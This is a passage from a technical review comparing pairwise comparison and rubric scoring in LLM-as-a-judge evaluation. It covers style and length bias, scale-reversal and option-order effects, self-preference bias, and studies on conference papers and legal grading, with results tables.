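Without the assertive tone, both methods were usually accurate, especially when the faulty answer broke several rules. Adding it made pairwise comparisons much less accurate for answers that broke one or two rules, but absolute scores stayed about as accurate as before.

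This result answers much of the objection about coarse scales. The judges' scores distinguished correct answers from faulty ones, and the faulty answers scored below the top of the scale, which left room for a style bonus. If the judges added the same bonus in both methods, as in the additive model of the previous section, a bonus large enough to outweigh a broken rule in a comparison should also have outweighed it in the scores. It mostly didn't, so style probably had a smaller effect when the judges read each answer alone.

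The evidence covers one style, two judges and one criterion, which is unusually easy to apply. The judges had instructions to check the formatting rules one by one, and an answer either follows each rule or doesn't. An assertive tone might have a larger effect on a separate score for a criterion such as reasoning clarity, where the judge has no such checklist.

The researchers also tested whether a system could climb a leaderboard by sounding more confident. They ranked six systems on MT-Bench by pairwise comparison and by absolute scores, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and ranked all six again both ways. The bottom three rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on absolute scores.

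This test is less informative about the two methods than the others, because each method had a different bottom three. These were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B under pairwise comparison, but Tripathi and colleagues list GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 under absolute scoring. The researchers therefore restyled a different set of answers for each method. GPT-4 had come first among the 28 systems in the original MT-Bench results, so a ranking that puts it near the bottom of six was probably a poor measure of quality, however stable it was.

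### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on pairs of answers where people had already chosen the better one. The answers in each pair differ in quality as well as style, so the experiment measures how often a judge is right rather than the effect of style alone.

The researchers took 319 misleading pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't follow the instruction. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route, while the worse one lists nine uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. Length is one of the things that mislead judges on these pairs. In the largest group of them, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred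 the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for people.

For ordinary material, Jeong and colleagues used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench and 358 pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench, where the human verdict is never a tie. The table gives how often each judge agreed with the human choice, as a percentage.

| Judge | Misleading pairs: scores | Misleading pairs: comparisons | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: comparisons | RewardBench: scores | RewardBench: comparisons |
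|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 | 76 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 | 90 | 94 |

Absolute scoring was more accurate than comparison on the misleading pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly, it was right on 36% of the misleading pairs. Guessing would be right on about half, so the attractive but wrong answers misled it. When it scored the answers separately, it was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Its gain from absolute scoring could therefore come entirely from failing to distinguish the better answer from the worse one.

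That explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, whose separate scores were right far more often than chance. Ties are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers averaged over the judge's score probabilities on these pairs, which produced fractional scores.

The advantage of absolute scoring on misleading pairs shrank as the judges improved, from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. The 2-point difference amounts to six of the 319 pairs and could easily be chance. Four judges from one company are too few to establish a trend, but the figures give little reason to expect a large advantage with a strong judge.

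The MT-Bench figures probably exaggerate the advantage of pairwise comparison over scoring. The judge gave whole-number scores, two equal scores counted as a tie, and a tie counted as wrong whenever people had preferred one answer. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with experts equally often under both methods when ties were excluded.

This problem doesn't arise with the RewardBench pairs, because the researchers again used fractional scores. Comparison was still more accurate for all four judges, but its lead for GPT-4o was 3.6 points, compared with 17.1 on MT-Bench. The two sets contain different pairs, so we can't attribute the whole difference to ties. Still, ties don't explain all of comparison's advantage on ordinary answers.

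### Analysing each answer before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues also looked at why comparisons went wrong. They had GPT-3.5 describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 pairs where it chose the worse answer. In 64 of those pairs, the judge had correctly described that answer's flaws but still chose it. In the main experiment, asking for explanations lowered the accuracy of comparisons on misleading pairs from 36% to 32% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 63% for GPT-4o-mini.

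Their hybrid method, PRePair, separates the analysis from the choice:

1. The judge reads the instruction and answer A, and writes an analysis of A.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for answer B.
3. It then receives both answers with both analyses and picks the better one.

In the example about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 first chose the long list of uses because it was more comprehensive. When it analysed each answer separately, it found that the list didn't give the single example the instruction required, and chose the vacuum cleaner answer instead.

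On the misleading pairs, the hybrid raised the accuracy of comparisons from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5, from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 78% to 81% for GPT-4. GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. The paper's headline improvement of 24.48% is an average of relative gains across six judges. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 if the higher of two conflicting baselines for Llama-3.1 is correct.

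To test whether analyzing the answers separately mattered, the researchers also had the judge write the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. Accuracy was then only 38% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4o-mini, so most of their improvement came from reading each answer alone. For GPT-3.5, writing its own grading criteria for each question before comparing the answers worked about as well, raising its accuracy to 54%. Combining this step with the hybrid gave 58%.

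On the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, the hybrid was as accurate as plain comparison for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but about 3 points less accurate for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It adds few calls to a large ranking because the judge can reuse each analysis. Ranking ten systems takes ten analyses per question in addition to the 90 comparisons.

*EigenBench* (2025), a method for measuring how well models' behaviour fits a written set of values, uses a similar procedure. The judge first reflects on each answer separately, then compares the two answers using a prompt that includes its reflections. The researchers report that this reduces some forms of judge bias.

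### Results from judges of 2025 and 2026

The judges in both studies date from 2023 and 2024. No one appears to have published a rerun of either experiment that uses newer judges and applies both methods to the same text answers.

The nearest equivalent is a study of speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), in which judges, including recent Gemini models, assessed audio clips whose loudness, emotion or content the researchers had altered. When the judges scored clips separately, they did not consistently favour richer content, but in comparisons they chose the richer clip 57 to 85% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the speech researchers draw the opposite conclusion, that comparisons reveal preferences which separate scores obscure. Richer content may also be a real improvement, in which case the judges were right to prefer it in comparisons.

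Other recent studies cover one method at a time. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested pairwise comparison with fifteen judges. They built answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of them. They estimated the bonus each judge gave for these clauses, where 0 means no effect. The bonus was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, and slightly negative for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the bonus can't be separated from quality without extra assumptions, the researchers use these figures only to compare judges with each other. They also had only three sets of answers for GPT-5.1 and one for Opus 4.8.

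In *VERA* (2026), small judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters reached only 65% and 70% accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs, even after special training. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of decided comparisons. This preference may not be entirely bias, since the longer summaries may have been better.

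Comparison still seems slightly more accurate than direct scoring on ordinary material. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash against human ratings of news items. Rankings based on comparisons were 0 to 4 percentage points more accurate than rankings based on direct scores. Because the study used news items rather than language-model answers, it supports the MT-Bench finding only indirectly.

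Separate scores from some newer judges also respond to style. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), seven judges scored correct answers that the researchers had paraphrased or padded. Three Claude models didn't penalise either change. But padding lowered the average score to 4.80 out of 5 for GPT-5.4 and 3.80 for Gemini Flash, and from 4.15 to 1.20 for Gemini Pro. A drop of almost three points is hard to justify if the criterion is correctness, even though a user might reasonably want a shorter answer.

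## Experiments on biases in rubric scoring itself

When a judge scores an answer on its own, no rival answer can affect the result. But the prompt still contains a numbered scale, a list of score descriptions and often several criteria, and changing their presentation can change the score of the same answer. The judge may also favour answers it wrote.

### Reversing the scale

If a judge follows the descriptions in a rubric, it shouldn't matter which numbers are attached to them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back, so a 2 on the reversed scale became a 4 on the ordinary one.

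Judges also change some scores when nothing in the prompt has changed. To allow for this, the researchers ran the ordinary scale a second time and calculated

reversal effect = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

Agreement here is the share of answers that get exactly the same score both times. The following figures are from SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings.

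| Judge | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary and reversed runs | Reversal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | about 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |

Gemma almost never changes a score on a plain repeat, so reversing the scale must have caused most of its changes. GPT-5.4 changes nearly as many scores when the scale stays the same as when it is reversed. The middle column doesn't show this difference, so the two judges look equally robust there. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out the same difficulty with experiments that reword a judge's instructions.

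The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks, which gave 35 cases. The reversal effect was above zero in 34 cases and above their tolerance of 2 points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger effect than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks, so larger models were not reliably better.

One possible cause is that judges are biased towards certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured this by asking models for random numbers within the scoring range. Llama tended to produce the highest scores, while Qwen and Mistral tended to produce 1. These biases changed when the prompt also described the grading task, so an evaluator would have to measure them again for each task.

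Suppose a set of answers deserves an average score of 3.5, and the judge's bias toward high numbers adds 0.3. On the ordinary scale, the answers get 3.8. On the reversed scale, they deserve 2.5 and get 2.8, which converts back to 3.2. The same bias therefore makes the judge look lenient on the ordinary scale and harsh on the reversed one.

A judge could also keep giving good answers high numbers when the scale is reversed, which would make only the reversed scores wrong. The test therefore measures how much a judge's scores depend on the numbering, and a large effect doesn't prove that its ordinary scores are bad.

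Some criteria were more sensitive than others. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when grading consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the source text, and most affected when grading coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check an answer against something outside it, which would make scores for factual accuracy less sensitive than scores for reasoning clarity. However, the seventh judge, GPT-5.4, was most affected on consistency, and safety was among the most affected categories on BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each question.

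Reversing the scale had less effect on the ranking of systems, because many of the changes average out. For most judges, it changed the SummEval ranking about as much as repeating the scoring with the original scale did. GPT-4o-mini was the clearest exception. On BiGGen-Bench, which had only four systems to rank, the top system changed for two of the seven judges.

### The order of scores and criteria

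A rubric that describes five possible scores is much like a multiple-choice question with five options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour options by their place in the list. Six open-weight judges graded each answer ten times, each time with the score descriptions in a different order, such as 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 or 5-4-3-2-1. Across the ten orders, each score appeared twice in each place, so a judge with no position bias should choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve.

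| Judge, on SummEval | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, so no single correction would work for every judge. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. Switching to a finer scale to reduce ties may therefore increase position bias.

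The order of the criteria also affects the scores when one prompt asks for several. In 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion tested, the score depended on where the criterion stood in the list. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8. For example, Qwen3.5-9B gave stories about half a point more than usual for engagement when that criterion came first.

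Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more but avoids this problem. It also prevents the halo effect, in which a judge's assessment of one quality affects its score for another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default for this reason.

If the score options appear in the same order for every system, much of the shift cancels when an evaluator compares the systems' averages. Choosing the best answer to a single question is more sensitive to the order. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt twice, once by the average score over ten orders of the options and once by the average over ten repeats in the standard order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, the top answer differed on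 21 to 38% of prompts.

Ties may explain some of these changes. The judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word, so repeats in the standard order gave nearly the same whole number every time. Averages over different orders are often fractions, which can separate answers that would otherwise tie.

### Score labels and scored reference answers

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to other parts of the prompt: replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals, reversing the order of the list, or adding a reference answer with its score attached. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench differed from those it gave with the ordinary prompt.

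| Change to the prompt | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 16.5% |
| Letter grades | 18.2% |
| Descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5% |

These figures include run-to-run variation, which the researchers didn't subtract. That variation can be large. In the scale-reversal study, GPT-5-mini changed 19% of its BiGGen-Bench scores on an identical second run.

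A prompt change that shifts a judge's scores can also improve them. Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed nearly half of GPT-4o's scores, but it also gave some of the highest correlations with human ratings of any version of the prompt. References with scores of 1 to 4 helped less, and they pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges towards the reference's score. An evaluator who includes only one reference answer should therefore choose one that deserves full marks.

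The labels had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. With Roman numerals, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on BiGGen-Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.575, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.542 to 0.514. These results give little reason to use one set of labels for every judge.

### Self-preference with pass-or-fail criteria

Replacing a general score with a list of yes-or-no questions might give a judge less opportunity to favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them, on two benchmarks where code can determine the correct verdict. Each criterion is a formatting instruction in IFEval and a test that a program must pass in LiveCodeBench.

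The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They divided the judge's false-pass rate for its own answers by its average false-pass rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | IFEval | 52 of 65 (80%) | 62% | 1.30 |
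| GPT-5 | IFEval | 7 of 32 (22%) | 15% | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 253 of 853 (30%) | 17% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven false passes, and its confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Most of the judges showed clear self-preference on LiveCodeBench.

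GPT-5's ratio of 20 may be partly due to its strength as a programmer, since the mistakes it does make may be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To test this, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one model of similar ability at a time, counting only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then between 5 and 12, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the effect.

Repeated misreadings could explain some of the rest. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing the solution may misread it again when judging, and pass its own faulty program without recognising it as its own. This would distort an evaluation just as much as favouritism. Recognition also seems to matter. Among nine open-weight judges on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

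The researchers also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass-or-fail criteria written by doctors. Many of these criteria are subjective and have no official verdict, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The two Llama judges, however, were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models.

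Self-preference was especially strong in conversations about communication and emergency referrals. The true effects may be larger than these figures, because the reference vote included models from the judges' own families. When the researchers left the judge's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

With the open-weight judges on IFEval, self-preference was still significantly weaker in rubric scoring with pass-or-fail criteria than in pairwise comparison. It was about as weak when judges gave each answer a single overall score, so most of the benefit seems to come from judging one answer at a time. A judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it sees another beside it.

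One remedy is a majority vote by a panel of judges. A panel of five models from different companies takes five times as many calls as a single judge. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's answers was 4.2 with the panel, compared with 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the panel lowered the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the panel did not clearly reduce the ratio.

The panel also created an imbalance. It passed Gemma 3 27B's failed programs less than half as often as those of unrelated models, whereas Gemma as the sole judge had passed both at almost the same rate. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the remaining ratio of 4.2 is further evidence that other judges have trouble spotting its mistakes.

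More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. Giving the judge an official answer is more promising. A study described in a later section found no self-preference when the judge had one.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge might also react to the wording of a criterion without properly checking the answer against it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, apply the HealthBench criteria to answers from four systems. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

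The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88%, depending on which system had written the answers. Balanced accuracy gives passes and fails equal weight, so always predicting the more common verdict would score 50%.

This result alone doesn't show that the judge is biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Many medical answers advise seeing a doctor, but few give the correct starting dose of a particular drug. Anyone who knew this could predict many correct verdicts without reading the answers.

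Two further tests are more informative. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers for each criterion, one that met it and one that didn't. The judge should have passed the answer that met the criterion and failed the other.

| Verdicts on the two answers | Share of 493 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Same verdict for both | 44.4% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |

A judge guessing at random would get both answers right 25% of the time, so Qwen2.5-7B did only somewhat better than chance. Some answers may not have met or failed the criterion as clearly as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand.

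In the second test, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict changed as expected for only 17% of answers from Gemma and 32% of those from Llama. Most answers failed under both versions of the criterion.

A judge is sometimes right to fail an answer on both versions of a criterion. If "gives the correct dose" becomes "gives a wrong dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both, so the second test is weaker evidence than the first. Both results come from one small judge, and stronger models may do much better. An evaluator can run the first test on their own judge, using a few dozen pairs of answers that a person has checked.

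### Shuffling the order and averaging both directions

To reduce position bias, an evaluator can score each answer several times, with the options in a different order each time, and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared ten different orders with ten repeats in the standard order, using stories and news summaries that people had also rated. Using different orders gave a clearly higher correlation with the human ratings, by 0.02 to 0.08, in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

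Using three orders gave about 70% of the gain from using ten different orders, and using five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Repeating the standard order ten times gave only 8% of the gain.

In the other four combinations, shuffling cancelled the position bias without clearly improving agreement with people. The researchers conclude that shuffling helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased, but this doesn't always hold. On the stories, Gemma-3-12B was more biased than GPT-OSS-20B, but shuffling raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings by 0.075 and left Gemma's almost unchanged.

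Some of the gain may come from averaging varied scores rather than from removing bias. At temperature 0, ten repeats are nearly identical, so averaging them adds little information. When the researchers raised the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between its scores and human ratings of the stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, but its position bias stayed the same.

Li and colleagues advise against random orders, which they found made scores less accurate. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because that study didn't average each answer's score over several orders, which removes much of the noise that a single random order adds. Random order also didn't hurt every judge. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on BiGGen-Bench rose from 0.57 to 0.59.

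Shuffling the criteria had a similar but less consistent effect. It took 8 to 12 calls per answer and clearly improved agreement with people in 6 of 12 combinations. For a rubric with four criteria, grading each criterion in its own call is usually simpler.

Changing the prompt needs no extra calls, but most changes had little effect on position bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced it by 1%, and asking it to check the answer step by step reduced it by 8%. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it by 34%, the most of any prompt change.

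The remedy for scale-direction bias is to score each answer on both the ordinary and the reversed scale, convert the second score back and average the two. In the example above, where a bias toward high numbers produced averages of 3.8 and 3.2, this would give the correct 3.5. The bias cancels completely only if the error is equally large on both scales. The method also doubles the number of calls.

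Averaging the scores from both directions improved the correlation with human ratings over a single ordinary score in 13 of 14 cases, but never by more than 0.04. Averaging two ordinary scores is a fairer comparison because it takes the same number of runs and also reduces noise. Kim and colleagues made this comparison with four judges on five benchmarks. Of the 20 cases, using both directions was clearly better than two ordinary runs in 4, clearly worse in 2, and not clearly different in 14.

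The largest gain was for Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, where using both directions was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs. This judge was apparently more accurate with the reversed scale on these answers, which would explain the gain without errors cancelling out. An evaluator who can make two calls per answer therefore has little reason to expect better agreement with people from reversing the scale than from repeating the ordinary run. Reversal is more useful as a check on a sample of answers before choosing a judge.

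Rewriting an unclear rubric can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people, as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found.

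## Studies that check both methods against human ratings

Experiments that alter an answer or a prompt show what can mislead a judge, but not how much this matters on ordinary material. To find out, researchers have a judge grade texts that people have already rated, once by absolute scoring and once by pairwise comparison, and check which method agrees better with the human ratings. One unusually large study of this kind uses research papers instead of language-model answers, because some conferences publish their reviewers' scores.

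### Ranking conference papers

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored every paper from 1 to 10, and the researchers used each paper's average score as the reference. They began with 232 papers, taking 30 at each score from 2 to 8 and all they could get at 1, 9 and 10.

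For absolute scoring, the judge read a paper's title and abstract and gave it a score from 1 to 10. The prompt described 5 to 6 as borderline and 7 to 8 as a solid paper worth accepting. For pairwise comparison, the judge read two abstracts and picked the better paper or called a tie. Each paper was in about ten comparisons with randomly chosen papers, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. Because Elo ratings have no fixed range, the researchers rescaled them so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

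The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlation with the reviewers, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.422 for absolute scores and 0.410 for Elo ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.127 to 0.151, so either method could be better.

The reviewers used the whole scale, but 97% of the judge's absolute scores fell between 6 and 8, a crowding called score compression. The judge used only five different scores for the 232 papers and gave 87 of them its top score. It was also lenient, scoring papers 2.1 points higher on average than the reviewers did. One paper, on mapping how a research field develops, got a 1 from all three reviewers and a 7 from the judge.

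Compression and leniency together make decisions that depend on a threshold unreliable. Huang and Zhou counted a paper as strong if its average reviewer score was at least 6, and had each method accept every paper it rated 6 or higher.

| 232 papers, threshold of 6 | Absolute scores | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak papers rejected | 6 of 140 (4.3%) | 93 of 140 (66.4%) |
| Strong papers accepted | 92 of 92 (100%) | 56 of 92 (60.9%) |
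| All decisions correct | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.034 | 0.267 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With absolute scores, the judge accepted 226 of the 232 papers and agreed with the reviewers on 42.24% of decisions. Accepting 226 papers at random would give 40.19% agreement on average, so

kappa = (0.4224 − 0.4019) / (1 − 0.4019) = 0.034

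Rejecting every paper would have been right 60.3% of the time, far more often than the absolute scores and nearly as often as the Elo ratings.

Huang and Zhou repeated the experiment on all 11,513 submissions that had reviewers' scores, using the average of three absolute scores and about 25 comparisons for each paper. The rank correlations fell to 0.204 for absolute scores and 0.142 for Elo. The full set is harder to rank because 61% of its papers had an average reviewer score between 5 and 7, whereas the first set had many clearly good and clearly bad papers. At a threshold of 6, absolute scores identified 0.5% of the weak papers and Elo identified 61.4%.

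### Moving the threshold

Elo's decisions may be better because it ranks papers more accurately, or only because of where its ratings fall relative to the acceptance threshold. Suppose reviewers give five papers 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and a judge gives the same papers 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.8 and 8.0. The judge's order matches the reviewers', but with a threshold of 6, the judge accepts all five. If the evaluator knows that three of the five deserve rejection, they can recalibrate by moving the threshold to 7.6, which makes every decision correct without changing the order.

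Huang and Zhou recalibrated both methods on the 8,655 submissions that were not withdrawn. Reviewers had scored 59.5% of these below 6, so the researchers set each method's threshold to reject the same share. For absolute scores, the new threshold was 7.67, the average of a 7 and two 8s.

| 8,655 papers | Absolute scores | Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with a threshold of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
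| Kappa after recalibration | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Judge calls per paper | 3 | 12.5 |

Recalibration took absolute scoring from useless to slightly better than Elo, with about a quarter as many calls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference after recalibration is 0.006 to 0.058, so the difference is small but probably real. Elo gained almost nothing from recalibration, because rescaling its ratings to a 1-to-10 range had already spread them around the threshold.

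The researchers also gave absolute scoring as many calls as Elo on the smaller set. Averaging five scores per paper raised its rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, above Elo's 0.410, and its recalibrated kappa was 0.296, compared with Elo's 0.225. But with the threshold left at 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 no matter how many scores they averaged, because averaging doesn't remove leniency.

Recalibration doesn't separate tied papers either. An evaluator who wanted the best 20 of the 232 papers would have to choose at random among the 87 with the top score. That would have worked reasonably well here, since 61% of the 87 were strong, compared with 55% of Elo's top 20. The ties would be a bigger disadvantage if a stronger judge could distinguish among the 87 by comparing them.

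### How far the result extends

The recalibration test assumes the evaluator knows what share of the papers deserves rejection. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate this share, for example from a sample that people have graded, and it may change from one batch to the next. Huang and Zhou therefore present the test as a diagnosis of what went wrong at the fixed threshold and don't recommend it as a procedure.

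Stretching the Elo ratings so that the lowest is 1 and the highest is 10 also makes the first result hard to interpret, because it pushes most ratings towards the middle whether or not the judge's verdicts are good. Part of the gap between 4.3% and 66.4% therefore comes from stretching only one method's scores. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same comparisons might also have ordered the papers better than Elo did.

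How an evaluator schedules the comparisons also matters. When the researchers used a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records in each round, the rank correlation on the smaller set was only 0.080. Eight rounds of wins, ties and losses can produce at most 17 different total scores, which left many papers tied.

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind the judges of 2026. On the 232 papers, Llama 3.3-70B produced rankings close to random with both methods. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.194 using absolute scores and 0.035 using Elo. Its Elo ratings put 75% of papers between 5.5 and 6.5, so pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee a wide spread. All three judges were given only titles and abstracts in these tests, which limits how well any method could have predicted the reviewers' opinions.

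### Comparisons and rubrics in legal grading

Legal writing is a harder test for rubrics because a legal question can be answered well in several ways, and experts often disagree about what makes an answer good. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys studies in which language models grade legal answers. Two of these studies used both rubric scoring and pairwise comparison, and their results conflict.

The result in favour of comparison comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task, with prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and clarity of reasoning. For each task, a practising lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with a rubric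 or compared them in pairs. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task. Fifty-one lawyers took part.

The prompts set the correct order, so the study tests the human graders as well as the model judges. The table shows how often the higher-level answer won, counting a tie in rubric scores as half a win, and guessing would give 50%.

| Grader | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
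| Lawyers | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |

Pairwise comparison did better than rubric scoring for the lawyers and for all eight model judges tested. It was also quicker for the lawyers, who took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric.

Yang and colleagues also pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task. The pooled comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the correct order, compared with 0.15 for the pooled rubric scores. The 0.91 reflects pooling more than the accuracy of individual lawyers. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, and if each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time.

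Length is the main reason for doubt, because the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have beaten everyone in the table. To test the effect of length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

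Suppose that length adds L percentage points when the excellent answer is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, and that all other differences add Q. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers therefore went with length, and with equal lengths the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% from rubric scores, although the two figures come from different mixes of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may also be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions and risks. The researchers ran this test only with people, so it remains unclear how much of Claude Opus 4.8's 89% depends on length.

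For GPT-5.4, much of the rubric's failure came from deductions. The rubrics award points for required content and deduct points for errors and irrelevant material. From the intermediate to the excellent level, GPT-5.4's average award rose from 9.4 to 10.3 points, but its average deduction also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0, which cancelled out the gain. Without deductions, its average rubric scores put two levels in the right order on 71% of tasks, averaged over the three pairs of levels, the same rate as its pairwise comparisons. The lawyers' rubric scores hardly improved without deductions. Their problem was that answers from different levels received the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria.

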